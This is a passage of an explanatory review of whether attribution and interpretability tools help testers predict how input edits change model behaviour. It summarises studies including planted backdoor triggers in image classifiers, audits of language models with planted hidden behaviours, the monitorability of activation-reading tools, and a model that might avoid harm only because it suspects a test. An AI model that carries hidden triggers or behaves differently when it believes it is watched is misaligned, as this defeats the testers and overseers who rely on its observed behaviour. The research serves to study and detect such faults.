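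Bilodeau and colleagues calculate how many runs it would take to do without attributions altogether. Suppose the output can change by at most L for each unit that a feature moves, and the tester wants to detect a change of size ε somewhere in a range of width δ. A bump of that height must be at least 2ε/L wide, since the output needs room to rise and fall. If the tester tries n random values in the range, the probability of hitting the bump is at least

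1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, each run has a 40% chance of finding the change, and five runs have a 92% chance. The number of runs needed grows exponentially when several features vary together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels of a watermark. A tester who only wants to know what happens when the watermark disappears needs far fewer, because that question is about one particular copy.

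Control edits can reveal some features that the attribution missed. If a control edit has an unusually large effect, the attribution probably marked an important part of the input as unimportant. A small set of controls will often miss such a feature. Suppose an input has 60 tokens and the decisive one is among the 55 with low scores. Five controls chosen at random from those 55 would include it 9% of the time, and 20 would include it 36% of the time.

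### A feature with a score of zero on every input

A tester can miss a relevant feature even after computing an attribution for every input in the data. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) construct a function of two features and a dataset whose points all lie on a ring. One feature's SHAP score is zero everywhere on the ring, although the function depends on that feature.

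In a toy example of how this happens, half of the pictures show a wolf in snow and half show a husky on grass. A classifier outputs "wolf" if its raw score is above 0.5.

| Picture | In the data? | Raw score | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky on grass | Yes | 0 | husky |
| Wolf in snow | Yes | 1 | wolf |
| Husky in snow | No | 0.8 | wolf |
| Wolf on grass | No | 1.8 | wolf |

The classifier gets every picture in the data right, but it fails on a husky in snow. To score the background of the husky on grass, SHAP averages over two orders:

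- If the background comes first, fixing it as grass gives an average score of (0 + 1.8)/2 = 0.9 over the two animals. The average over the data is 0.5, so the contribution is +0.4.
- If the animal comes first, fixing it as a husky gives an average score of (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.4 over the two backgrounds. Fixing the background as grass then lowers the score to 0, so the contribution is −0.4.

The two contributions cancel, so the background scores 0. The same happens for the wolf in snow. A tester who moved the husky into snow would find the failure in a single run, but the attribution gives no reason to try it.

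The cancellation depends on the model's outputs for combinations that never occur in the data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore recommend shuffling each column of the data separately before computing the scores, so that all combinations can occur. They prove that if a feature then scores zero on all of these combinations, the model doesn't depend on that feature for any of them. In the toy example, the background scores 0.2 or −0.2 on every picture after shuffling. Shuffling columns is easy with a table. Shuffling the individual pixels of photographs would produce nonsense, so the tester would have to cut out the animals and paste them onto other backgrounds, which is already a counterfactual test.

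Their function and the toy classifier show that a feature may not be safe to ignore even if its score is zero across a whole dataset. Both were built to produce misleading SHAP scores, so they don't show how often ordinary training produces such a cancellation.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

In the earlier experiment with dogs on bamboo and birds against the sky, every picture contained the planted scenery. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied a harder case, in which the user doesn't know what the shortcut is and may not have a picture that contains it.

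In one study, researchers trained networks to estimate a child's stage of development from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays, and recognise dog breeds. They added a cue to the training pictures of only one class: a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background.

To confirm that a network relied on the cue, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes. They counted the network as relying on the cue if it then assigned more than 85% of these pictures to the cue's class. A normal comparison network switched fewer than 10% to that class. This check is a counterfactual test, and the researchers could run it because they knew which cue to add.

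They measured the visual similarity between maps on a scale where identical pictures score 1 and random ones score close to 0. The table gives the results for the hospital tag, with ranges covering the three tasks. The first two columns of figures give each map's similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. The last column gives the similarity between the two networks' maps on pictures without a tag. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network.

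| Method | Match to tag, network relies on it | Match to tag, network ignores it | Match between networks, no tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.51–0.71 | 0.42–0.76 | 0.32–0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49–0.76 | 0.48–0.73 | 0.33–0.41 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.47–0.79 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.35–0.39 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.76–0.88 | 0.61–0.81 | 0.64–0.75 |

The maps highlighted the tag both when the network relied on it and when it didn't. For dog breeds, the gradient maps matched the tag slightly better for the normal network (0.76) than for the one that used the tag (0.71). A tester would identify these misleading highlights by removing the tag and seeing that the normal network's output stays the same.

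Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps give no sign of the shortcut on pictures without the tag. The figures support this best for guided backpropagation, whose maps looked much the same for both networks. For the other methods, the two networks' maps were only weakly similar. But that difference might not reveal the shortcut, because two normal networks might differ as much, and a tester usually has no normal network for comparison. A map also can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture. A tester would do better to examine pictures from every class, as the researchers who discovered the source tag on horse photographs did.

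The blurred background was harder to find than the tag. All four methods did poorly at indicating it, even when the researchers knew it was there. A blur has no outline to highlight on a map, so a person looking at the map may see at most that the background matters.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 (definitely would not recommend) to 5 (definitely would). The researchers told only some participants about possible shortcuts. The study included SmoothGrad, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how strongly a class depends on a concept that the user supplies as example pictures, and influence functions rank the training pictures that most affected an output. The table gives the median ratings.

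| Explanation | Normal, not told | Normal, told | Shortcut, not told | Shortcut, told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the TCAV group clearly rejected the classifier with the shortcut, and only when warned. SmoothGrad lowered the median rating of that classifier from 4 to 3, so its maps may have raised some doubts. Participants could not test any such doubts by editing a picture and rerunning the classifier.

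### Planted triggers

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) tested attributions on faults they had planted themselves. They trained an image classifier to give a particular wrong answer whenever a picture contained a trigger. Adding a smiley emoji, for instance, made the classifier label 95.8% of pictures "bullfrog". The researchers knew where the trigger was, so they knew which pixels a good attribution map should mark.

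They applied 16 attribution methods to 100 pictures with such patches, using two network designs, and measured how well each map correlated with the true position of the patch. They compared the methods with an edge detector, which outlines the shapes in a picture without using the classifier. Only occlusion consistently beat the edge detector, though five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than it on average.

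Casper also scored the maps by their average pixel-by-pixel difference from the true position and compared them with a blank map. Of the 16 methods, all but occlusion, again the exception, usually did worse than the blank map.

He cautions that an attribution can score worse than a blank map and still be informative, because a map can draw a person's attention to the trigger without matching it exactly. For example, the patches used in training measured 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 picture, or about 8% of the area, so a blank map would be off by only 0.08 per pixel on average. A map that marked such a patch perfectly but gave every other pixel a faint score of 0.1 would be off by 0.09, so it would score worse than the blank map even though it would lead a tester straight to the patch.

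Casper adds that a blank map is in one sense an easy baseline to beat, since a map that marked a single pixel of the trigger and nothing else would beat it. The poor results therefore show that most of the maps spread a good deal of attribution over the rest of the picture. The search depends on how often the trigger would be among the few regions that a tester edits first, which these results don't measure.

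The benchmark also made the task easier by including the trigger in every picture. Casper and colleagues point out that methods which explain a model's outputs on existing data can't reveal a fault whose trigger is missing from that data. If no test picture contains the emoji, even accurate attributions will miss it. The tester would have to add new objects to the pictures, and attributions of the original pictures don't directly indicate which objects to add.

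### Checking explanations from outside

Sometimes the tester gets the attribution from the company that owns the model instead of computing it, and the company may have reasons to make the model look good. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask whether an outsider could detect false explanations by comparing them with the model's decisions.

In this setting, an auditor can't choose which inputs to examine, but receives a random sample of them, such as job applications, with the model's decision and an explanation for each. Each explanation gives a region around the input and a simple rule that should match the model's decisions within that region. Gradients and LIME fit this description if they are treated as linear approximations, but SHAP doesn't, because it has no clear region.

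To check a rule, the auditor needs other inputs from the same region. Let λ be the probability that a random input falls in the smallest region. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that the number of inputs the auditor needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/λ, and that about this many are enough. If λ is one in a million, an auditor with 10,000 applications has only about a 1% chance of finding even one in that region, and so will almost certainly have nothing to check the rule against.

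The regions can be very small when inputs have many features. In one example, the data lie on three nested spheres in d dimensions, and the classifier separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any straight-line rule over a ball around that point either disagrees with the classifier on at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of all the data, which is less than one input in a billion when there are 20 features.

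This result doesn't apply to a tester who can run the model on inputs of their own choosing, because they can make a nearby input instead of waiting for one to turn up. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg suggest that greater access could remove the obstacle. The result shows only that an outsider with limited access may be unable to tell whether an explanation is false, not that explanations usually are.

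In counterfactual testing, the danger of relying on a supplied attribution is that it may leave out a feature that matters. A lender could provide attribution maps that never highlight an applicant's postcode, and a tester who edited only the highlighted features would never change it. The tester can avoid this by computing the attribution independently or by editing the postcode regardless of its score.

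### Explanations built on a stand-in for the model

Some explanations of language models have another source of error. The units inside these models usually respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to imitate part of the model using features that are easier to label. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, call such networks interpretable replacement networks. They studied sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct the model's activations, and transcoders, which reproduce the output of one of its components.

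They compared the 20 most active features for a sentence with the 20 most active for a paraphrase. They measured overlap as the number of features on both lists divided by the number on either, so two lists with ten features in common score 10/30, or 0.33. When the paraphrase replaced one word with a synonym, the average overlap ranged from 0.37 to 0.79 across nine combinations of model and replacement network. When a language model rewrote the whole sentence, it ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. In one example, a synonym swap changed the leading features from ones about growing a pathogen to ones about workplace culture.

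Ladner and Althoff then used formal verification, which proves a bound for every input in a region instead of testing a sample. For a transcoder, they look for the smallest δ they can prove such that

|component's output − transcoder's output| ≤ δ

holds for every entry of the output and every activation in the region. For GPT-2, an early language model, they found a substantial gap that grew in later layers. Retraining one sparse autoencoder with this bound in mind reduced its proven gap by about 90%. Even so, they could prove that only two or three of its top 20 features would survive a paraphrase.

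The model itself may cause some of this instability. GPT-2 changed its next-word prediction for 21% of the single-synonym paraphrases, and an accurate explanation should change when the computation does. So the overlap figures alone don't show that the replacement networks are wrong. The proven gap is better evidence because it comes from comparing a replacement network directly with the part of the model it imitates.

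Ladner and Althoff did not test attributions over the input, so their results don't show that such attributions are equally fragile. Gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion use the model itself, so they can't inherit errors from a replacement network. LIME is a partial exception because it also fits a simpler model, though only around one input. The scores from any of these methods may still change after a paraphrase, which is a reason to recompute them after each edit.

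## Whether interpretability tools improve on editing and rerunning

A tester who can edit an input and rerun the model at will can measure the effect of any edit directly, so an explanation is worth computing only if it saves runs or leads to an edit the tester would not otherwise have tried.

### Casper's objection

Casper, who ran the planted-trigger benchmark, doubts that attributions help testers much. They show only which features of an existing input influenced the model, so they are little help with inputs very different from the ones a tester already has. He thinks a tester could learn the same things by running the model on test examples and noting which features go with which outputs. He knows of no paper that compares the two approaches.

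For the wolf classifier, this would mean sorting test photographs by output and noticing that most of the ones it labels "wolf" contain snow. But if nearly all the wolves in the test set stand in snow, neither this pattern nor test accuracy can show whether the classifier relies on the snow.

*EIS II*, one of Casper's blog posts, tells a parable about an image classifier that often mislabels Black people. A researcher, Alice, works out which neurons are involved, but a repair based on her theory causes new errors. Bob, who knows nothing about neural networks, notices that the training data contains very few Black people, and retraining on more representative data mostly fixes the problem. The story is largely invented, so it isn't evidence about which approach usually works, but it sets a reasonable standard by comparing explanations with methods that take less effort.

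Casper makes one exception, for contractors who attacked an injury classifier using a tool that highlighted tokens and ranked substitutes. He calls the result impressive but notes that it took a lot of human effort and covered only texts close to the originals.

The source tag on the horse photographs looks like another exception. Anyone browsing the pictures could have spotted the tag, but researchers got the idea of pasting it onto a car from the heat maps. *Position* (2025) similarly argues that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody has named in advance, such as a false cue in a medical model, even if simpler methods do better with known concepts.

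### People who could edit and rerun freely

*Explain, Edit, and Understand* (Arora, Pruthi et al., 2021) tested whether attributions help people who can already edit an input and rerun the model. Participants edited hotel reviews to flip a BERT classifier's prediction of whether each review was genuine or fake. They had three minutes per review, saw the classifier's new output after every edit, and could not change the experience the review described.

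Some participants also saw highlighted words, which updated as they typed. After every two practice reviews, they edited a test review without highlighting. The table gives the share of reviews where they changed the verdict.

| Aid during practice | Practice reviews | Test reviews, no aid |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.0% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 14.4% | 7.7% |
| Integrated gradients | 23.6% | 13.6% |
| Word weights from a simpler model | 32.2% | 21.3% |
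| The same weights and a list of 40 cue words | 40.6% | 31.6% |

Integrated gradients helped participants while they could see the highlighting. This is direct evidence that an attribution can help testers beyond what they gain from editing and rerunning, but with about 25 people in each group, the true gain could be anywhere from 1 to 17 percentage points. The gain disappeared when the highlighting was removed, which matters less to a tester who can keep the highlighting on screen.

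LIME didn't help, even though participants followed it. About two-thirds of the time, the first word they replaced was among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most.

The most effective aid came from a simple model that gives each word a fixed weight. Arora and colleagues trained it to imitate BERT's predictions on 13,700 other reviews. Building it requires only BERT's outputs on many examples, so its success partly supports Casper, who recommends studying such outputs.

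### CHIVE

In August 2026, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, asked whether newer interpretability tools help to predict the effects of edits on language models. To get enough edits with known effects, they built an automated procedure called CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits). It has four steps:

1. **Sample.** Collect 30 responses from the target model to each prompt. Most prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
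2. **Screen.** Have Claude Opus 4.6 read the responses and flag unexpected behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes/no question that identifies the behaviour in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** Have an agent run 5 to 15 experiments. Each one edits the prompt, collects 30 new responses and measures how often the behaviour now occurs.
4. **Verify.** Have a separate judge score how well the experiments support the agent's explanation, and keep only the cases with high scores.

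A full investigation costs about $2, not counting the cost of running the target model.

In one case, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain an animation script that contained this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min,

where "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma usually gave the range as 2 to 9, as though "max" were the upper limit.

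The agent tried the following edits.

| Version of the prompt | Responses with the wrong range |
|---|---|
| Original, with "max" and "min" | 87% |
| Renamed "a" and "b" | 3% |
| Only "max" renamed, to "a" | 17% |
| Only "min" renamed, to "offset" | 7% |
| Renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% |
| Renamed "range" and "offset" | 20% |
| Surrounding code removed | 93% |
| Comment added to explain both parameters | 73% |
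| Request added to look for bugs | 43% |

The parameter names are a background feature, because renaming them doesn't change what the function does. Removing the surrounding code is a useful control because it is a much larger edit than renaming two parameters, but it didn't reduce the errors. Renaming either parameter alone removed most of the errors, so they depend mainly on the two names appearing together.

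The agent also considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to seem helpful. It rejected this because 43% of the responses were still wrong when the prompt asked for bugs. That conclusion is too strong, since asking for bugs halved the error rate. Such mistakes don't affect the evaluation that follows, which uses only the measured effects of the edits.

### Predicting the effect of an edit

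The researchers turned the experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often a behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counted as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. The false claims are plausible because they come from edits that the investigating agent chose to try. After removing claims with vague causes, effects that did not recur, or edits that changed several things, they had 1,294 claims about Gemma.

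A second model, the predictor, read the conversation and a claim, and estimated the probability that the claim was true. It could not run the edit. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools that read Gemma's activations:

- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions in plain language about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in words. As Anthropic explains, a description counts as good if a second copy of the model can reconstruct the activation from it.
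- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features at chosen tokens, each with a short label.

The table gives the predictors' AUROC, which is the probability that a predictor rates a randomly chosen true claim as more likely than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing would score 0.5.

| Information available | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
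| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor, and two made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The tools also failed to help when the target was Qwen3-8B, with or without written reasoning, and when the researchers restored the claims they had filtered out. Changing the number of tool calls allowed, or the number of tokens per call, made no reliable difference. The researchers had Claude Fable 5 spend a night trying to improve the prompts and settings for each tool, without success.

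### Why the tools did not help

The predictors did use the tools' output. In the random-number case, the natural-language autoencoder described Gemma as probably generating an integer between min and max, which helped the predictor see that the names were misleading.

In another case, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc". The name appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool, and changing that default stopped the behaviour. But the autoencoder's descriptions mentioned famous streamers, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name. It had given a probability of 0.56 that the edit would change the behaviour, and it lowered this to 0.32.

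Karvonen and colleagues found that the tools usually described both the edited feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The descriptions the predictor requested from the natural-language autoencoder included such a link for only three of 479 true claims. Weaker clues appeared for 47% of the true claims and 30% of the false ones. Adding these clues to the transcript-only predictions raised AUROC by just 0.001, so the transcript apparently already contained most of the information in them.

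The tools also made predictions of no effect more likely. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor's accuracy rose from 74% to 81% on false claims but fell from 73% to 63% on true ones.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) gives a reason to expect vague output from this tool. The tool is trained to produce text from which the activation can be reconstructed. Text can make that possible by identifying the activation, even if it doesn't correctly describe what the activation does. This is a plausible explanation of the missing causal links, but it doesn't apply to activation oracles, which are trained to answer questions correctly.

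The activations may also contain relevant information that the tools don't output. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect information about a hint in the prompt, but that none of three tools that turn activations into text conveyed it in a form a monitoring model could use. Better tools might therefore improve results on CHIVE's claims, although detecting information about a hint is easier than working out which of many features caused a behaviour.

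Interpretability tools had helped in earlier tests, where researchers trained a model to have a hidden habit and an agent had to find it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this training leaves conspicuous traces, such as an active concept that appears nowhere in the prompt. In ordinary behaviour, the cause is already in the prompt, among many other things that might have mattered. Even for hidden habits, varying the inputs can work better than using these tools. *AuditBench* (2026) tested agents on 56 models with planted behaviours and found that the most successful agents used a second model to generate varied prompts, without looking inside the target.

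### What CHIVE's evaluation left out

All three tools read activations, so the evaluation does not cover attributions over the input. The rules would have excluded occlusion because it reruns the model, but they would have allowed a plain gradient, which the researchers did not test.

The predictors were also given each edit and had to judge its effect. Finding a new edit is a different task, and the source tag suggests that explanations can help there. The paper's appendix contains a small related test on four behaviours whose causes other researchers had reported after using a natural-language autoencoder. In one, a model answered an English prompt in Russian because its training data had paired translated prompts with untranslated responses.

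Karvonen and colleagues described each behaviour without its cause and asked two older Claude models for their five best guesses at the cause. For every behaviour and model, the reported cause was among the first three guesses in at least 6 out of 10 attempts. This weakens the case that researchers needed the autoencoder to think of these causes. But the researchers wrote the descriptions after learning the causes, and they didn't compare searches for new edits with and without a tool.

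Karvonen and colleagues stress that their evaluation is a proxy, since anyone who can run the target model could measure the effect of an edit instead of predicting it. Interpretability tools are most useful when no clean edit exists. Most of the behaviours they tested were also fairly simple, such as coding mistakes. They still consider the result discouraging for harder cases, and recommend treating causal claims from these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

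*Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the results, includes a personal comment from one of the researchers, who calls the evaluation a fair test that lowered their confidence in the tools, but not a test of the tools' best use. For example, a model might avoid causing harm because it suspects it is being tested. To check this, a tester would need a convincing scenario without signs of testing, which can be very hard to write when the harm is serious.

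The comment also gives an example from the evaluation where a tool could have helped. A prompt asked Qwen3-8B to choose two television shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. Qwen chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses and cited the show's popularity in its written reasoning. When the agent moved the show from the top of the list to the bottom, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. A tool that flagged the show's position would have suggested this edit. An attribution over words could highlight the show's name but could not show directly that its position mattered, as with the order of rows in a table.

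### Training models to predict the effects of edits

Karvonen and colleagues also used CHIVE's experiments as training data. They showed a model one of its own responses and a claim about an edit, and trained it to answer yes or no. They trained Qwen3-8B on 36,824 claims and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B on 40,368. The larger model also investigated its own behaviour, so its training didn't depend on a stronger model.

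On new investigations, both models came within 0.03 AUROC of Opus 4.8, which read the same transcripts. Without the quality filters, the smaller model scored 0.015 higher than Opus and the larger one scored 0.033 higher.

The training also improved the models' answers about hints, which it had not covered. In one test, a user described a personal dispute and gave an opinion on whether the person who wrote about it was to blame. The researchers then asked the model whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B always answered yes. Afterwards, it answered yes in 82% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict and 9% of those where it had not. Qwen3.5-397B improved much less. It always answered no before training, and afterwards it answered yes in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had changed its verdict.

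A model might succeed at this task by using information about its own internal state or by learning which edits tend to affect it. To separate these possibilities, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the same claims about Qwen3-8B. Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did, and the same was true with the roles reversed. The models had therefore probably learned general patterns in the target's behaviour, which another model can learn equally well.

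Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words was less successful. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations were worded confidently but often gave wrong causes and suggested wrong edits.

Predicting an edit's effect does not replace running the model on the edited input. A prediction that takes little compute could still rank candidate edits before a search, much as an attribution ranks words, but Karvonen and colleagues did not test this.

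### Tracing a known edit through a model

Rerunning a model on an edited input can show that the edit affects the answer, but not how. In October 2026, Im, Oldfield and colleagues published a method for studying how, in *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*. They gave two small reasoning models descriptions of personal disputes and asked whether the writer of each description was in the wrong. Their edit added a sentence in which the user suggests that the writer was.

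The suggestion lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for a small version of DeepSeek-R1. In 500 responses from each model, keyword searches and manual checks found explicit mentions of the suggestion in 4 from Gemma and 113 from DeepSeek. The keywords may have missed some mentions, but a person reading the reasoning would often have seen no sign of the suggestion's influence.

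To rule out random variation between responses, Im and colleagues keep one response fixed and run the model on it twice, once with the suggestion in the prompt and once without. At each token of the response, they compare the probabilities the model gives to possible next tokens. This step is an edit and a rerun, so any tester who can see the probabilities could do it without an interpretability tool.

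They measure the gap between the two sets of probabilities with the KL divergence, which is zero when they are identical:

KL(p‖q) = Σᵥ p(v) log(p(v) / q(v)).

They then train a small network F to close this gap by changing the model's activations. At a middle layer, it replaces the activation hⱼ at token j with

h′ⱼ = hⱼ + F(hⱼ).

For example, the activations might come from the prompt with the suggestion, and the target would be the probabilities without it. The researchers measure success as

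recovery = 1 − (average KL after the changes) / (average KL before them).

Suppose the model gives "guilt" a probability of 0.6 and "suspicion" 0.4 as the next word without the suggestion. With the suggestion, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.7, so the KL divergence is 0.192. If the network moves both to 0.5, the divergence falls to 0.020 and the recovery is about 90%.

Recovery for DeepSeek was 47.8%, but only 20.4% when Im and colleagues instead trained the network to reproduce the other prompt's activations, even though the activations matched better. For Gemma, training on activations could make the output probabilities match worse than making no changes. Activations that match better can therefore be a worse guide to behaviour.

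To find out which tokens matter, the researchers used integrated gradients to divide the reduction in KL among the changes at individual tokens. The baseline is no change at any token, and the path scales all the changes up together. They checked the scores by undoing one change at a time, using the five with the largest scores in each response and five random ones. The median rank correlation between a change's score and the effect of undoing it was 0.58 for Gemma and 0.68 for DeepSeek. The size of the change predicted the effect less well, with correlations of 0.36 and 0.53. Correlations were lower when the researchers included every token from a small sample of responses, so the scores are better at picking out the main tokens than at ranking all of them.

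Many of the highest scores fell on spaces, line breaks, punctuation or the words of the question, rather than on words that carry the reasoning. To test whether these tokens matter in the original model, Im and colleagues removed the added network and copied the activations at those tokens from one prompt's run into the other's. This recovered 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. Across the tests, it recovered 2.3 to 8.1 times as much as copying activations at the same number of random tokens. This is good evidence that the tokens carry part of the suggestion's influence, but more than 80% of the gap remained.

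Im and colleagues present their method as an example of how activations can add to what the written reasoning shows. This is compatible with CHIVE's negative result, because they change activations, whereas CHIVE's predictors could only read them. Their method starts from an edit somebody has already chosen, and they have tried it with only one suggestion on one kind of question. The method can help explain a reliance a tester has found by editing and rerunning, but it doesn't show that looking at activations would have led the tester to the edit.
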